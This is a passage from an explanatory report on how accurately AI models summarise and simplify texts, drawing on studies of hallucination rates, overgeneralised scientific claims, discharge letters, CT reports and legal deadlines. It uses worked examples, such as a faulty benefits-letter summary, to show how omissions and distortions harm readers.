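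| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 | Vectara, late 2025 | over 10% each |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Vectara, late 2025 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Vectara, March 2026 | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Vectara, March 2026 | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FaithJudge, 2025 | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | FaithJudge, 2025 | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | FaithJudge, 2025 | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | FaithJudge, 2025 | 16.4% |
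| Qwen2.5 72B | FaithJudge, 2025 | 20.7% |

Companies have since replaced all the models in the table with newer ones. The cheap, fast Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better than far more capable models. One possible reason is that models trained to reason tend to add their own conclusions, which is against the instructions.

Models small enough to run on a phone keep people's letters private, but they may summarise them much less accurately. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote unfaithful summaries of 17% of news articles from one collection, and a 1-billion-parameter version did so for 64%. On chat conversations, the rates were 30% for the larger model and 83% for the smaller one.

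Rankings also depend on the test. GPT-5 came first among 37 models in the University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, which tested models in Chinese and also covered factual knowledge. The detectors are not fully reliable either. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes both of Vectara's tests, acknowledges that hallucinations are still hard to detect automatically. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of accurate summaries, a perfect model would appear to have an error rate of 5%.

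The rate counts a harmless extra detail the same as a wrong date, so a rate of 10% doesn't mean that one summary in ten is dangerous. Some of the other nine may be unsafe, because a summary of the pool notice that said only "The pool will close for repairs on 4 June" would pass despite leaving out the rest of the notice.

### Scientific findings stated too broadly

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for a subtler fault. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and checked whether each made a broader claim than its source. They counted three kinds of change:

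- from a specific group to a whole category, as when a result for some patients becomes "the treatment works"
- from the past tense to the present, as when "was associated" becomes "is associated"
- from a finding to a recommendation.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had a summary that made a broader claim than the original. The "accuracy" prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

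| Model (tested March 2025) | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Twenty of the abstracts already made a broad claim, so Llama's 73 were out of the 80 that didn't. Asking for accuracy led to more broad claims from every model that received both prompts except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt may have encouraged them, but they did not test this. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%, but most chatbot users can't change that setting.

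The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with experts' summaries from a medical journal's digest. The odds of containing a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. If a third of the expert summaries had contained broad claims, about 71% of the AI summaries would have, roughly twice as many.

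Some changes don't matter to an ordinary reader. "Bariatric surgery is associated" with fewer cancers is a natural way to report that it "was associated" with fewer. A more misleading change appeared in DeepSeek's summary of an abstract about a procedure for patients with a threatened limb. The abstract concluded that the procedure was safe and could be performed successfully, but the summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option". The researchers did not publish separate totals for harmless and misleading changes. Advice on plain language probably makes both kinds more common, because it favours short sentences in the present tense.

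Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same hallucination rate on FaithJudge, but Llama broadened findings more than three times as often. A model's good score on one kind of error therefore does not reliably predict its score on another.

A later study, *Generics in science communication* (2026), offers a possible explanation. Language models rated broad scientific claims more highly than the public or scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred broad wording for reporting research, which people disliked. The study supports the earlier finding but doesn't replicate it or show how often the models of late 2026 broaden the texts they summarise.

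### Why omissions are hard to notice

Omissions are harder for a reader to catch than invented statements, because they leave nothing in the summary to question. The person who was told to chew an ointment could at least compare the false instruction with the tube. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that in sensitive areas an omission can do as much harm as an invented fact.

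Detecting omissions is difficult for software too. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, made 80 pairs of meeting summaries. The summaries in each pair differed by one fact, such as a quantity or a qualification, which only one of them included. Even when given the fact to look for, the best existing method they tested would correctly rank a summary with the fact against one without it only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

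Their own method changes the source instead of searching the summary. It might replace "nearly three quarters" of schools with "nearly two thirds" and measure how much less probable the same summary becomes:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that a language model gives to each token of the summary. Δ should be large if the summary includes the fact, because the altered source makes that summary much less likely, and near zero if the summary leaves the fact out. Using Δ ranked 76% to 83% of pairs correctly, depending on the model. But Δ also changed when the source was harmlessly reworded, and correcting for this lowered the accuracy to between 59% and 62%. The models were small, and a leading 2026 model would probably do better. A person with only the summary has a harder task than either method, because nobody has told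 them which fact to look for.

Qualifiers, exceptions and negations are especially easy to lose because a sentence usually still reads as good English without them, as when a summary drops "not" or "unless you have a family card". An exception may also be in a separate sentence, far from the rule it limits, and a program that looks for the main topic will give that sentence a low score. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) treats the loss of qualifiers as a distinct type of error, such as when "may acquire" becomes "will acquire". It also describes errors in which separate claims are merged. For example, if a bank expands its share-trading desk in London and opens a bond-trading operation in Frankfurt, a summary may state that the bank is expanding both businesses in both cities.

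Summaries of speech also lose expressions of doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges, the equivalents of "I suppose". Formal hedges increased in some versions, but by less than the conversational ones fell. Although many hedges are only verbal habits, a hedge is sometimes the listener's only clue that the speaker is guessing.

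Some evaluations now check for these losses directly. A checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) has a separate question on whether the summary keeps negations, conditions, qualifiers and exceptions.

### The risk over many summaries

A small error rate adds up for someone who uses summaries every week. Suppose 2% of summaries contain a serious error and the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one summary makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Each summary then has a 98% chance of being sound, and the chance of at least one serious error in 50 is

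1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The 2% rate is an assumption. At 1% the chance would be 39%, and at 5% it would be 92%. Vectara's figures can't replace the assumption because they include trivial errors and exclude omissions.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Vectara found more hallucinations in summaries of longer and more complex articles, so people with complicated paperwork probably face a higher error rate. Suppose half of all readers have simple documents, with errors in 1% of summaries, and the other half have difficult ones, with errors in 3%. The average is 2%, but the chance of at least one error in 50 summaries is 39% for readers with simple documents and 78% for those with difficult ones.

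A systematic fault would concentrate errors even more. If an app left footnotes out of every summary, and 2% of users each had 50 documents with conditions in the footnotes, those users would get 50 errors each and everyone else would get none. The average would still be one error per user, but a user's chance of getting any errors would be 2% instead of 64%.

For the same reason, a second summary from the same model is a weak check on the first. Peters and Chin-Yee had several models summarize the same texts again and found no significant change in how often the summaries contained broad claims.

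## Medicines and hospital letters

People misread medicine labels and hospital letters so often that AI versions may leave fewer people misinformed, even with occasional errors. In most trials, readers understood simplified hospital documents better than the originals. But the AI models left out some safety information, and in a trial with cancer patients, 4% of simplified scan reports contained a severe factual error before radiologists reviewed them.

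### How often people misread medicine labels

In *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels* (2006), Davis, Wolf and colleagues showed eight pharmacy warning labels to 251 patients at a public hospital clinic in Louisiana and asked what each one meant. They counted an answer as correct only if it covered everything on the label. The table shows the share of correct answers for six of the labels, by patients' reading level in US school grades.

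| Warning label | Sixth grade or below | Seventh to eighth grade | Ninth grade or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take with food | 78% | 86% | 86% |
| Do not chew or crush, swallow whole | 46% | 85% | 78% |
| Do not drink alcohol with this medicine | 42% | 65% | 60% |
| For external use only | 8% | 64% | 78% |
| Refrigerate, shake well, discard after a date | 8% | 18% | 22% |
| No dairy products, antacids or iron within an hour of this medicine | 0% | 6% | 14% |

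The label "For external use only" is another example of a text that is harder to understand than its reading grade suggests. It scored below first grade on the Lexile scale, which measures sentence length and how common the words are, yet only 8% of the weakest readers could explain it. Davis and colleagues suggest that the wording is unfamiliar and doesn't tell people what to do. "Put this on your skin and do not swallow it" is longer but probably clearer. Some patients took another label, "Do not chew or crush, swallow whole", to mean that they should chew and crush the pill before swallowing it.

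Davis and Wolf also led a study in which 395 patients at three US clinics explained the dosage labels of five common medicines. California Healthline's *Patient Safety* reports that 46.3% of all the patients, and 37.7% of those with adequate literacy, misunderstood at least one label. According to Northwestern University's *Study Finds Many Patients Don't Understand Their Prescription Medicine Labels* (2006), people reading at sixth-grade level or below could read back "take two tablets twice daily", but only a third of the patients with limited literacy could explain it. The most common mistake was to take two pills a day, half the prescribed dose.

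These patients could read the words on the label but did not understand them, so text-to-speech would only repeat the confusing sentence. Rewording the label as "Take two tablets in the morning and two in the evening" might help, though the program would have to assume that this is what the doctor meant.

Poor eyesight may also explain some of the errors. MDedge's *Low literacy limits label comprehension* describes an editorial in which Dean Schillinger pointed out that the researchers had not accounted for patients' vision or cognitive function.

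The risk grows with the number of medicines. Belachew, Sendekie and colleagues (2023), in *Misunderstanding of dosing regimen instructions among patients with chronic diseases receiving polypharmacy*, interviewed 400 patients in Gondar, Ethiopia, who were each taking at least three. The patients misunderstood the instructions for 20% of their medicines, and 50.8% of them misunderstood at least one. The second figure is about what the first would lead you to expect. Patients had 3.5 medicines on average, and if errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be

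1 − 0.8³·⁵ ≈ 54%

Of the 118 patients who could not read or write, 58% misunderstood how often to take a medicine, compared with 6% of the 52 patients with a diploma or degree.

### What patients understand when they leave hospital

Patients leaving hospital are given more information than a bottle label contains. In *Patient Comprehension of Emergency Department Care and Instructions*, Engel, Heisler and colleagues (2009) interviewed 140 patients or their carers after emergency visits about the diagnosis, the treatment, care at home and when to come back, then compared their answers with the medical records. They found that 78% did not fully understand at least one of these topics. Those who had misunderstood something were aware of any difficulty only 20% of the time, so most would have had no reason to ask for help.

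Hagerman, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, found similar problems among 90 patients at a city hospital. The median patient fully understood 40% of the topics that applied to them. Sixty percent knew what their new medicine was for, 30% knew its name, and 18% knew which warning signs meant they should return to hospital. More than half of the patients had low health literacy (difficulty finding, understanding and using health information), so the figures may be worse than average.

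These percentages should not be pooled, because the studies counted errors differently. Counting everyone who gets at least one of five labels wrong gives a higher figure than counting wrong answers to a single label, and both emergency studies required complete answers. The studies still show that the original document is a poor standard of safety, even when every word in it is correct.

### The first tests of AI versions

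Early studies assessed the text without testing how well readers understood it. In one of the first, published in March 2024, Zaretsky and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite 50 hospital discharge notes. According to NYU Langone's *Artificial intelligence model makes doctors notes more patient friendly*, the average reading level fell from 11th to 6th grade, and a score based on 19 features that make health material understandable rose from 13% to 81%. Neither measure shows whether a patient could state the right dose after reading the note.

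Another early study, *Patient-Representing Population's Perceptions of GPT-Generated Versus Standard Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, was a randomised survey in which respondents did not know who had written the instructions. Of the respondents, 69% rated the GPT version's medication section easy to understand, compared with 58% for the standard one, but neither this difference nor those for the other sections were statistically significant. The standard instructions had already been written for patients, so they left less room for improvement than a note written for doctors.

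### A test with 553 patients at Duke

*A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well patients understood four discharge notes and GPT-4's plain-language versions of them. (This is not the Kumar team that studied plain-language organisations.) The notes covered heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and a complication of diabetes. Patients of Duke University's health system each read two originals and two rewritten notes. After each note, they answered four multiple-choice questions about the reason for admission, what happened in hospital, the medicines and the follow-up appointment.

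| Average per note | Original | GPT-4 version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 4) | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 16) | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Reading time | 324 seconds | 158 seconds |

The share of wrong answers fell from about 53% to 23%, a much larger improvement than the Google trial found for general readers. One reason may be that the originals were harder. However, the medicine question asked which drug was part of the patient's treatment, so a correct answer doesn't show that the reader knew how much to take.

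The researchers also gave GPT-4 favourable conditions by trying several prompts and keeping the one that gave the most readable and comprehensive results. A patient who pastes a letter into a chatbot will usually get a first attempt that nobody has compared with others. According to the slides by Kumar and colleagues, the chosen prompt asked for "a detailed summary" for a patient with low health literacy. The notes were therefore partly summaries, which helps to explain why reading time halved.

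2 Minute Medicine, a medical news service, reports that only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled completed the study, and that those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and without a bachelor's degree. Dropout doesn't make the comparison between versions unfair, because everyone who finished had read both kinds, but the results describe only people who were able and willing to get through four medical notes and a questionnaire. About 71% of those who finished had at least a bachelor's degree.

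Patients with less health knowledge gained more from the GPT-4 versions, so the average gain might have been larger if more of them had stayed in the study. But some may have left because even the simplified notes were too hard, in which case the measured gain is too high because it leaves out people this kind of rewriting doesn't help.

The study also found larger gains among Black and Hispanic patients. The result for Hispanic patients is very uncertain because the sample included only about 11 of them (2%). The result for Black patients is more reliable because there were about 177. In a preliminary analysis that adjusted for health literacy, Black patients scored 0.63 points below White patients on the originals and 0.22 points below them on the GPT-4 versions. Any easier text would narrow the gap somewhat, because a reader who already gets three of the four questions right can gain only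 one more point.

### Unedited letters in Turin

Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, tested unedited GPT-4 rewrites of discharge letters. They wrote a fictional discharge letter in Italian and showed either the original or GPT-4's version to 341 adults recruited through social media. Each person's version depended on whether their age was odd or even. The median comprehension score was 2 out of 5 with the original and 4 with the GPT-4 version. In a second study, 791 medical and nursing students read a longer letter, and their median score rose from 3 to 4 out of 6.

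Better organisation and explanation probably account for most of the gain. In the first study, the new letter was only slightly shorter than the original (365 words against 388) and scored about the same on an Italian readability formula.

Neither group got significantly better at finding the date of the follow-up appointment. A date is already plain in the original, so there may have been little to simplify.

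The results for education differ from those at Duke. With the original letter, the adults' scores did not differ significantly by education. With the GPT-4 version, people with degrees scored higher than those who had left education after middle school. The original may have been so hard that schooling barely helped, since people with no healthcare background had a median score of 1. A clearer letter can therefore help the average reader greatly while widening the gap between strong and weak readers.

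About a quarter of the adults who started did not complete the comprehension questions. The share was almost the same for both letters, so drop-out is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The researchers collected the data in 2023, when GPT-4 was new.

### The safety points that GPT-4 left out

A reader can't understand information that the rewritten letter leaves out. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. Doctors listed 24 things that a patient should learn from each of three German discharge letters, on high blood pressure, diabetes and diabetic kidney disease. 48 actors, trained to play patients in medical teaching, read the original and GPT-4 versions of one letter in random order. They answered questions in their own words, with the text still on the screen.

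The table shows how often they stated a point in full. The figures for preventing complications come from subtracting the other categories from the study's totals.

| Type of information | Original letter | GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Appointments and other follow-up tasks | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Lifestyle and managing the disease | 39.7% | 42.6% |
| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |
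| All points | 38.5% | 45.7% |

The gain for medication was probably large because the GPT-4 letter explained in sentences what each drug was for, while the original listed the drugs in a compact table without explanation. Advice on complications is harder to convey because the patient has to connect a symptom with an action, such as recognising that shaking may mean low blood sugar and acting on it. Even with the GPT-4 letter, the actors did not mention 37% of the points about complications at all.

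GPT-4 left out five of the 72 safety points altogether. The researchers excluded these from the analysis of both letters, so the percentages in the table measure how well people understood the information that survived the rewriting. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If all five points count as missed for the GPT-4 letter, the share of points stated in full falls from 45.7% to

45.7% × 67/72 ≈ 42.5%

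If readers of the original letter would have stated those five points as often as the others, the original's figure stays at 38.5% and the GPT-4 letter's advantage shrinks from about seven percentage points to four. Holderried and colleagues found the same overall pattern in their own analysis using all 72 points.

The average result therefore seems sound, but it does not help someone who needed one of the missing points and could read only the simplified letter.

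The actors were also unlike most patients. They were not ill or worried about themselves, and 24 of the 38 whose education was known had a university degree. The researchers expect real patients to understand less of both letters.

### Scan reports for cancer patients

*A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), led by Philipp Prucker at the Technical University of Munich, studied 200 people with cancer who read their own results after a routine CT scan to see whether the disease had changed. The researchers assigned them alternately to the standard report or a version simplified by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that ran on the hospital's own computers.

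*AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* (Technical University of Munich, 2025) describes a trial in which patients read either an original CT report or a simplified one. The median reading time was seven minutes for the original and two for the simplified version. Of the patients given the simplified version, 80% said it was easy to understand, compared with 9% of those given the original. The trial didn't test comprehension, so it can't show whether patients who found the report clear had understood it correctly.

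Radiologists reviewed all 100 simplified reports and corrected them where necessary before patients saw them. They found these problems:

| Problem | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Omission | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Inappropriate addition | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Because some reports may have had more than one problem, between four and eight of the 100 contained something severely wrong or missing. The sample is small, so the long-run rate of severe factual errors could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Llama 3.3 overstated medical findings more often than any other model in the tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, so a newer or more careful model might do better.

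Patients in the trial liked reports that a model had drafted and a radiologist had checked. The trial does not show what would happen if patients received the unchecked drafts, which are closer to what they get when they photograph a report and ask a chatbot to explain it.

One published example shows how hard it can be to separate explanation from addition. The radiologist's original report noted a small pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart). The simplified version explained this in plain words but also called it "a common finding" and left it to the doctor to decide whether it needed attention. The quoted part of the original contains no such reassurance. The reassurance may be true and kind, but a patient could take it as the radiologist's opinion of their own scan.

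The review *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and members of the public rated their understanding at 4.04 out of 5 for the simplified versions and 2.16 for the originals. Errors occurred in 7.2% of simplified reports, and clinically significant errors in 0.9%. The 0.9% figure is weak evidence that serious errors are usually rarer than in the Munich trial, because it comes from only two studies, and their definition of a clinically significant error may differ from the trial's definition of a severe one.

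Patients' confidence can rise more than the quality of the text justifies. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, 26% of patients were confident that they understood the original report, and 98% were confident that they understood the summary. Radiologists judged that 83% of the summaries represented the findings very or extremely well, so some patients were presumably confident about summaries that a radiologist had rated lower.

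None of these trials checked whether patients took their medicines correctly at home or avoided another hospital stay. They also tested letters, notes and reports rather than the short labels on medicine bottles, which have less wording to simplify and where each number matters more. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* describes a study planned at an Italian hospital that will use patients' own documents. In it, 200 adults with heart or kidney conditions will have documents matched to their health literacy and checked by clinicians. The software will also compare each discharge report with a recording of the discharge conversation and list anything that appears in only one of them.

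### How errors can fall in number but become harder to find

An invented example shows how to weigh better understanding against new errors. Suppose 30% of patients misunderstand an original medicine sheet. With an AI version, only 10% misunderstand, but 3% of the versions are wrong, and everyone who receives a wrong version ends up misinformed. The share of misinformed patients is then

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10 = 0.127

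or about 13%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 patients.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Original | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Received a wrong version | 0 | 30 |
| Received a correct version but misunderstood it | 300 | 97 |
| Total misinformed | 300 | 127 |

The AI version leaves 173 fewer people misinformed. It would remain better overall unless more than about 22% of AI versions were wrong. For comparison, at most 16% of the Munich reports had any recorded problem before correction, and many of those problems were not severe.

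The 30 people with a wrong version will find the same wrong dose each time they read it, even if they understand the sheet perfectly. Patients who misunderstand a correct sheet can discover their mistake by rereading it or going through it with someone else.

Suppose each patient goes through the sheet with a relative, who corrects half of the misunderstandings but has no other document to compare it with. Without AI, 150 patients remain misinformed. With AI, the relative corrects about half of the 97 misunderstandings and none of the 30 wrong versions, so about 79 patients remain misinformed. That is still far fewer, but the relative's corrections raise the share of errors due to wrong versions from 24% to 38%. A pharmacist with the original prescription could catch both kinds of mistake.

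The AI version also misinforms some people who would have understood the original. If wrong versions are equally likely for everyone, that is about 21 of the 30. A hospital that looks only at the total would see an improvement and miss that the software left these patients worse off.

A blind person could gain more, since they may be unable to read any of a printed medicine box without a tool. But people who know they can't read a label can ask someone, and an app that reads 200 mg aloud as 100 mg removes their reason to ask.

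### Why severity matters as well as frequency

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose an average misunderstanding of a correct sheet does one unit of harm and an average wrong version does s units. For 1,000 patients, the total harm is 300 units with the original and

97 + 30 × s

with the AI version. The two are equal when s is about 6.8. If a wrong AI version did seven times as much harm as an ordinary misunderstanding, the AI would do slightly more harm in total even though it misinformed fewer than half as many people.

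People can also make dangerous mistakes when they read medicine labels themselves, so AI errors are not necessarily worse. According to Northwestern University, the most common mistake with dosage labels was misreading the amount. Reading "teaspoon" as "tablespoon", for example, triples the dose, which may do little harm with a mild cough syrup but could be fatal with a strong painkiller.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a study in which Williams and colleagues evaluated GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. They found invented content in 42% of the summaries and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, but judged the average potential for harm to be low. The average can be low even if a few errors are dangerous. If 99 errors each do one unit of harm and one does 500, the average is about 6.

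The dangerous errors may be hard to notice. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) attributes most failures in its system to subtle distortions or over-interpretation rather than invention. In rare but severe cases, the summary both missed content and misstated facts. Longer summaries were more complete but no more faithful to the source, so asking for more detail may recover a missing warning without making the rest of the text more accurate.

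Some newer evaluations record the severity of an error separately from its type. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests AI systems that explain discharge notes to simulated patients. It compares each claim with the note and also rates it as appropriate, questionable or harmful. The table leaves out the "questionable" rating.

| The claim compared with the note | Clinically appropriate | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
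| Supported by the note | Faithful relay | Relayed harm |
| Contradicts the note | Drift | Wrong instruction |
| Neither supported nor contradicted | Ungrounded but plausible | Unsafe advice |

If an AI tells a surgical patient to watch for fever when the hospital's note does not mention it, the advice counts as ungrounded but plausible, not as harm. "Relayed harm" means that the note itself is dangerous and the AI repeats it accurately, which can happen even when the AI has a perfect score for faithfulness.

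*DischargeBench* reports wrong instructions and unsafe advice as separate rates because both are harms the AI itself creates. The classification covers only claims the AI makes, so missing warnings need a separate check. In the Munich trial, severe omissions were as common as severe factual errors.

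## Legal, tax and benefits letters

Letters about benefits, tax or housing often require the reader to act by a certain date, and readers can lose money or the right to appeal if an AI tool omits a single phrase. In tests on legal texts, language models often left out exceptions and got time limits wrong. Very few tests used the kind of letter people receive at home, so there is much less evidence than for hospital letters.

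### Why these letters are hard to shorten

Many of these letters give a deadline as a period of time instead of a date, so the reader has to work out when it ends. The period may run from the date on the letter, the day it arrived or the day the reader learned of the decision. In New South Wales, people have 14 days from when they first learn of some workplace safety decisions to seek an outside review, according to FBEU's *Provisional Improvement Notice Received 03.10.2025* (2025).

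Rules for counting deadlines also vary. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that German law starts the count on the day after an event, but on the day itself if the period is tied to a named date. A deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. The hour can matter too. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Miss G Mangwanya v National Association of Citizens Advice Bureaux* (2025), an appeal due by 4pm arrived at 6.24pm, which made it a day late. A summary that gave only the date would have left out the 4pm cutoff.

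Some ordinary words also have a legal effect. "We may ask you to repay £70" leaves the office a choice, while "you may ask for a review" gives the reader a right. If an AI tool changes the first "may" to "will", the reader will think the office has already decided to ask for the money. "Without prejudice" on a settlement offer usually means that neither side can use the offer in court as an admission, but a tool might wrongly simplify it to "fair" or "unbiased".

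Appeal rights usually come near the end of a letter, after the amounts and reasons, in standard wording that looks unimportant. They may also be on a page the reader forgot to photograph.

### A benefits letter and a faulty summary

Here is an invented decision letter dated 2 June:

> From 15 June we will pay you £85 a week in Housing Support instead of £120, because another adult now lives with you. This reduction does not apply if that person is a full-time student. We may ask you to repay £70 we overpaid you in May. If you disagree with this decision, you have 28 days from the date of this letter to ask us to review it. You can appeal to a tribunal only after we have reviewed the decision.

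A chatbot might summarise it like this:

> Your Housing Support will go down from £120 to £85 a week on 15 June because another adult lives with you. You may also have to repay £70. If you disagree, you can ask for a review within 28 days of getting the letter. You will keep getting £120 a week until the review is finished. After that, you can appeal to a tribunal.

The summary is clear and gives the correct amounts, reason, and order of review and appeal, but it contains one error of each kind.

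| Error | Letter | Summary | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No reduction if the other adult is a full-time student | No mention of students | A reader with a student lodger accepts the cut and loses £35 a week, or £1,820 a year |
| Distortion | 28 days from the date of the letter | 28 days from getting the letter | If the letter arrives on 8 June, the reader expects a deadline of 6 July. The real one is 30 June, so a request on 3 July is too late |
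| Addition | Nothing about payments during a review | Payments stay at £120 | The reader budgets for money that does not come, and is £350 short after a ten-week review |

The errors make each other worse. A reader who doesn't know about the student rule has less reason to ask for a review, and one who expects full payments to continue has less reason to hurry. Correcting all three errors would not make the summary longer, because the invented sentence is longer than the missing exception.

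### Tests on laws and tenancy questions

The closest test of simplification used laws instead of letters. Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, asked four models to explain 60 articles of Vietnamese criminal, civil and land law in simple terms, with a practical example. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-1. Each explained every article twice, and five law students checked the 480 explanations. They found 594 errors, about 1.2 per explanation.

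| Error | Number found |
|---|---|
| Wrong or irrelevant example | 167 |
| Legal term misinterpreted | 98 |
| Exception or limitation left out | 85 |
| Core element left out | 80 |
| Important nuance lost | 73 |
| Invented information | 71 |
| Self-contradiction | 20 |

Grok-1 made the fewest errors and never left out a core element, but it omitted exceptions about as often as the others (21 times, compared with 19 to 23). Le chose articles known to be complex, many with several exceptions, so the models would probably make fewer errors on simpler texts.

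People without legal expertise nevertheless rated the explanations as easy to read. The four models' average readability ratings from 253 people were between 4.4 and 4.9 out of 5. Claude 3 Opus scored highest for legal accuracy but also made the most errors, 196. A high overall score therefore does not rule out mistakes in the conditions that decide a particular reader's case.

In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 300 questions about renting a home in New South Wales. Two legal experts judged the answers. The basic version of the system looked up legal material before replying. It reached the right conclusion on 82.3% of questions, but 20.7% of its replies contained a serious failure, such as an unsupported deadline, a rule from the wrong place or a dangerous omission. These figures imply that at least nine replies reached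 the right conclusion but still contained a serious failure.

The researchers then added safeguards one at a time:

| Version | Right conclusion | Serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 82.3% | 20.7% |
| Checks that the legal material applies | 83.0% | 15.7% |
| Builds the answer from selected evidence | 83.7% | 11.7% |
| Checks each statement against its source | 83.7% | 8.0% |
| Can also ask a question, decline or refer the user to someone else | 84.0% | 5.7% |

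The usual accuracy score barely changed, but serious failures fell by almost three-quarters. A larger model might fail less often to begin with, but the test questions were tidier than the accounts real tenants give.

### Working out the deadline

In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) gave language models six UK employment judgments and the relevant law, after removing any sentence that revealed the deadline. The claims had to be brought within three months "beginning with" an event such as dismissal. Someone dismissed on 10 March therefore has until 9 June, although time spent attempting conciliation doesn't count towards the limit.

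GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, gave the exact deadline in three of six cases. In two of its seven answers (one case came under two laws), it correctly worked out that the claim was late but then said the claim was in time. Across three GPT models, this happened in six of 21 answers, and the reverse never happened. This error is worse for readers than the reverse, because they will wait if they wrongly believe they have time but may still ask for help if they wrongly believe they are late.

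*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 correctly counted the days between two events in Chinese court cases 98% of the time. When it had to decide whether a legal time limit had expired, it scored about 60 out of 100, or 70 when allowed to reason first. This harder task requires the model to choose the right rule and the right starting event before counting.

Zhyrko and colleagues tested a system in which a language model finds the dates and an ordinary program does the counting. They changed the key dates in the real cases to create 427 variations. When the system gave an answer, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a small language model answering the same questions directly. But the system gave no answer to a third of the questions, and all the variations came from the same few cases.

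A legal professional also tried the tool on three Dutch and EU immigration documents. All 18 entries it extracted were correct, but it missed six relevant dates and warned about only two of those six. It also counted one deadline from the date of the decision, although the legal period started when the person was notified. The faulty summary of the benefits letter contained a similar error.

### What lay readers and public bodies have tested

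Few studies have measured whether AI helps ordinary readers understand legal texts. In the Google trial, Guidroz and colleagues found a gain of only 3.5 percentage points on legal passages. For *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 Chinese readers without legal training and interviewed six. The readers had trouble following the structure and meaning of court judgments, checking explanations and knowing what to do next. The team then built a tool that links each explanation of a judgment to the passage it came from.

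Published results from public bodies that use AI to simplify individual decision letters are hard to find. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports on two pilots of a chatbot that answers questions from the UK government's published guidance. More than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to subject experts and automated checks. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the question.

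The chatbot answers from general guidance and cannot access a person's records, so these figures do not show how well it would explain a letter. Some users wanted an adviser who could see their records. In a randomised trial in the United States, a chatbot for benefits caseworkers improved their accuracy by an average of 40%, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. The caseworkers already knew the benefits system, so the result may not apply to someone reading a letter alone.

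Medicine has better evidence, probably for several reasons. Hospitals employ researchers and can recruit patients as they leave, while benefits and tax letters are private and go to people's homes. The law differs between countries and changes often, so test results from one place may not apply elsewhere or later. The right answer may also depend on facts that the letter doesn't contain, which makes a fair test harder to write.

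### Missed deadlines and wrong filings

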